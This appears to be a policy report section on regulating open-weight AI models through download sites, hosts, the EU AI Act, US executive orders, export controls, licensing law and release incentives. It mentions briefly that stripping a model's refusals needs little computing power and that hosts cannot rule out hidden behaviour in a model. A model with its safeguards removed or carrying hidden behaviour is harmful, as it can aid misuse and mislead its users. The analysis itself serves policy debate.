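Before a developer releases an open-weight model, a government can require tests, make the developer remove dangerous knowledge from the model, or forbid publication. After release, no single decision covers every copy. The government can still fine the developer, which may make the next model safer but leaves the current one in circulation.

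Download sites are a weaker point of control. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but the files kept circulating. A government could still require Hugging Face to scan uploads for malicious code. Ordering the site to remove a model would deter casual users, but a determined attacker would only have to find one other copy.

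After release, hosts are easier to regulate because they have customers, records and expensive machines. A government could require them to check customers' identities, filter requests and report abuse. This would work best for the largest models, which few people can run at home. It would not affect attackers who have their own hardware, and it would probably push some customers towards hosts in other countries.

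Governments can also regulate the businesses that use a model, through purchasing rules, disclosure requirements or bans in sensitive sectors. These rules suit risks to the user, such as insecure code or dependence on a foreign supplier, because a bank, for example, will usually obey an order to stop using Qwen. Criminals will ignore such an order, so it does very little about misuse.

### The European Union

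The EU has gone furthest in regulating developers directly. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the Act, the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The later deadline applies to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 and the first Qwen3 models, but not to gpt-oss, which was released three days after the duties began.

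The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those whose capabilities could cause serious large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk, the same computing threshold that Anthropic proposed for American law. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, is above the threshold at roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, which partly answers the objection that computing power is a poor measure of danger.

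| Duty | Ordinary proprietary model | Ordinary open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
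| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption is narrow. It removes some paperwork for less powerful models but does not apply to the models that cause most of the concern.

Publishing a model's weights isn't enough to qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The licence must also let people use, modify and share the model freely, and the developer must publish information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict commercial use or require a separate agreement from larger users. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail because it sets conditions for companies with more than $20 million in revenue. Unlike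 the Open Source Initiative, the Act doesn't require developers to release their training code.

The Act requires developers to assess their own models and notify the Commission when a model passes the threshold, but they do not have to wait for approval. If a model later proves dangerous, the Commission can order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is a strong power over a company that runs its own model, but a recall of published weights would only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

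These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the original computing power. This spares a small firm that adapts a model to Danish contracts from those duties. Removing a model's refusals also takes far less computing power than the threshold, so people who publish "uncensored" versions will generally be exempt too.

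The Act can also be hard to apply to foreign developers. It covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, but the Commission has little leverage over a company with no European staff or assets. A developer can also exclude Europe in its licence, as Meta did for Llama 4, while the files remain easy to download. In such cases, the guidelines treat a European company that builds the model into a product as the model's developer. This closes a loophole, but the duties then fall on a company that may know very little about how the model was made.

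### The United States

Stated American policy on open weights has been fairly consistent. In 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, weighed the benefits of open models for competition and privacy against the risks to security, and recommended monitoring the models rather than restricting them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for leading American open models "founded on American values". It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, and promised to improve access to computing power for startups and academics. Two weeks later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

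The plan left the issue unresolved. A White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security omitted open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Advances in hacking during 2026 also led the administration to take more interest in developers' upcoming releases.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Its main measure is a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, the law firm McDermott explains. The order also tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity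 and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Those prosecutions can proceed whether the attacker used an open-weight or a proprietary model.

Officials finished the details of the review in August but did not publish them, so what is known comes from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by American companies. The difference hardly matters, since a voluntary American scheme cannot compel the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai to take part.

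*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the White House's AI review covers proprietary American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking skills, as measured by benchmarks. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify. Open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jumped.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption for open-weight models, even though developers cannot repair them after release as they can proprietary models. American open-weight models were months behind the frontier, so government testers would already have seen similar capabilities in proprietary models and could warn defenders. That reasoning fails if an open model is unusually good at one dangerous task, or if nobody acts on the warning. An exemption based on measured capability would be safer than one based on how a developer distributes its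 model.

The framework's secrecy is harder to defend. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework for selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not released it on 10 September. A small developer that might later lose its exemption could not find out what the tests would involve.

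Later that month the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the industry instead of regulating it. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), six frontier developers took part, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could set standards for American open-weight releases, but its members would include companies that compete with those releases.

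### The reported plans against Chinese models

US officials discussed restricting Chinese models in 2025, well before Kimi K3, according to an Axios report summarised in iFeng Tech's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026).

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to special trade restrictions.
- The National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office discussed official security warnings about the labs.
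- The White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' safety and accepted liability for security incidents.
- The Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that would have restricted the models under its powers over supply chains.

The draft rule dates from the summer of 2025, when the Action Plan promised support for open models. None of the four measures took effect, because other officials feared they would hold back innovation. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Kimi K3 revived the idea. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article on the same report, quotes Chinese experts who predicted that restrictions would expose weaknesses in American AI.

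The Entity List mainly limits what Americans can supply to a listed company, so it is poorly suited to stopping them from downloading models the company gives away. Security warnings would cost little and could help buyers if officials published their evidence. The liability rule could amount to a ban on hosting, since no host can guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviour. It would also favour large cloud providers that could bear the legal risk.

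By November the administration was considering a milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, and the government had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

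Two Republican House committee chairs had already opened an investigation into companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, which had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

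Disclosure would help customers who care where a model comes from, but they would learn little about risk from a bare statement of its origin. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, which it owns, that it had substantially retrained its copy of Qwen and ran the model entirely on its own systems. Under the plan, its disclosure could look the same as that of a company that sends customers' data to a server in China. A useful rule would also have to require software suppliers to tell their customers which model an application contains.

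### China

The Chinese government has also endorsed both openness and control. In his July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in the first of four points about AI, and for "security and controllability" in the second. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press that observers who heard only the first point misread the speech. Xi has long described development and security as depending on each other, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to equal emphasis on both. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two for open weights.

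China's 2023 rules on generative AI mostly regulate services offered to people in China. A company that launches a public chatbot there must follow the state's content rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The rules exempt development work that does not reach the Chinese public. The government can therefore control what most of its citizens see while still allowing people abroad to download the models' weights.

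This helps explain why the Chinese government has tolerated open release. Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to restrict open models because dissidents could use them, though many predict it eventually will. Running the strongest models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars, and anyone who used one to reach a large audience would still have to post on platforms that verify identities and monitor users. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger for restrictions, although they had evidently not prompted any by August.

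Webster wrote before GLM-5.3 showed that an open-weight model could build complete attacks, and before the commerce ministry proposed its export controls in October. The draft controls would let Beijing keep selected models in China without abandoning its general support for openness. They are more consistent with the unsettled policy he described than with a decision to close the ecosystem.

### Export controls on models

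American export law has mostly restricted proprietary models, although open ones spread more easily. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the most powerful models' weights. The rule excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the department does not currently enforce the rule, and that nobody could practically contain published weights.

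The June 2026 order against Anthropic used another power, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first making a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it covered access to models as well as the models themselves. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company has exported anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to a model in the United States and receives an answer, because the weights never leave the country.

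The order, a single letter, took two proprietary models away from every user in the world, and Anthropic agreed to further safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. A similar letter to an open-weight developer would work only if it arrived before release.

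Controls meant to keep published weights from foreign users would also require developers to check who each user was and stop users from passing on the files. According to a second article in Just Security, such checks would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse at home. The article recommends judging each model separately. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". Chips and unreleased weights are the obvious candidates because they are scarce or secret, unlike weights already copied to thousands of hard drives.

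### Licensing and free speech

A licensing system would require developers to get permission before they publish a powerful model. In the United States, this could conflict with the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to block speech in advance. Whether the First Amendment applies depends partly on whether model weights count as speech.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both under its export rules. A district court ruled that the paper and the source code were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional, as Lawfare recounts. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The case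 therefore left no binding appellate ruling in that court about software, including AI models.

The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for NTIA, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Lawfare's article on Bernstein disagrees and denies that there is a general right to distribute weights. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads weights to learn what the developer thinks. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also considers the free-speech objection weak. Its writers agreed on this even though they disagreed about the merits of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

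The argument that weights are mainly functional seems stronger, but a court might be more sympathetic to a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) sensibly proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though the legal question is still open.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the First Amendment did not protect it. Under similar rules for AI, an agency might have 30 days to test a model and would then have to persuade a judge that publishing it was dangerous. The agency would also need clear published standards, which the secret American framework does not provide.

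Such protections would make a licence harder for officials to abuse, but they would also have drawbacks. A judge might need evidence that the agency wanted to keep secret, such as attack instructions that the model had produced. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could publish the model, and nobody could reverse that.

### Bans and mandatory tests

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. That depends on which activity the law forbids. A government could stop domestic developers from publishing open-weight models, and could probably stop most large companies from using or hosting a banned model. A ban on possession would be much harder to enforce, because officials would have to find files on private computers. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly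 reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright American ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded.

A ban limited to Chinese models would also raise costs for small companies because the United States lacked enough mature, cheap open-weight alternatives, according to the Axios report. Sacks accused the leading closed labs, which he called a duopoly in revenue, of trying to use the government to remove open competitors. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that free substitutes are little threat if customers value the best models enough to pay for them, and that customers who switch have decided the extra quality is not worth the price. It describes the more plausible complaint about Chinese models as a trade dispute.

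That is a good objection to a ban meant to protect American companies' revenue. It doesn't address misuse, but a ban on business use would do little to prevent that anyway. The best argument for limited restrictions is the risk to the buyer. A government could reasonably keep a model with unexplained behaviour out of its power grid without forbidding a game studio to use it.

Mandatory testing targets misuse more directly. Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models before release would go further than the EU's rules, under which developers mostly test their own models, and much further than the voluntary American review. Testing alone is a fairly light burden. If the best open-weight model trails by 93 days, a 30-day review would extend its lag to about four months. The harder choice is whether a developer may release a model that fails. The test provides only a warning unless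 failure blocks release, which would make it a licence that needs the same legal protections as any other.

Tests of open-weight models would have to cover modified versions, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. The benefit of testing would also depend on how many foreign developers took part.

### A safe harbour and other incentives

Governments can also reward developers for safer open releases. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a way to do this in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). The leading American labs want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft, distillation and other security threats. Under the proposal, labs that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once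 each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The release schedule is meant to let companies plan their products around the next American open model, which they cannot do now because such releases are voluntary and irregular. Regular releases would give companies a cheap alternative to Qwen or DeepSeek. The labs could still sell their newest models privately.

The bargain has weaknesses. A lab that published each model a year after launch would meet a predictable schedule, but its published models would trail far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and customers who choose the best available model would have little reason to switch. A lab that feared distillation more than it valued cooperation could decline the offer. Cooperation on security could also lead to agreements about prices or release dates, so the exemption would need narrow limits and someone to enforce them. The safe harbour covers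 only antitrust, so it would not protect a developer from a lawsuit by someone harmed by a modified copy of its model.

Hedlin would instead have the federal government promise to pay American developers tens of billions of dollars, only on delivery, for frontier open-weight models that met set standards for performance and safety. Agencies that need customised models on their own machines would give preference to secure American ones. Hedlin argues that this would also help negotiations with China, because an American proposal to limit open-weight models would look less like an attack on a rival's industry if the United States had comparable models of its own.

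The plan would be expensive, and public money could produce models that few people wanted. The plan would largely avoid the free-speech problem, since developers could refuse the money and publish as they liked. Before paying, the government could require developers to filter dangerous knowledge from the training data and let outsiders attack the model. Chinese models would remain available to anyone, including people who wanted a model without those protections.
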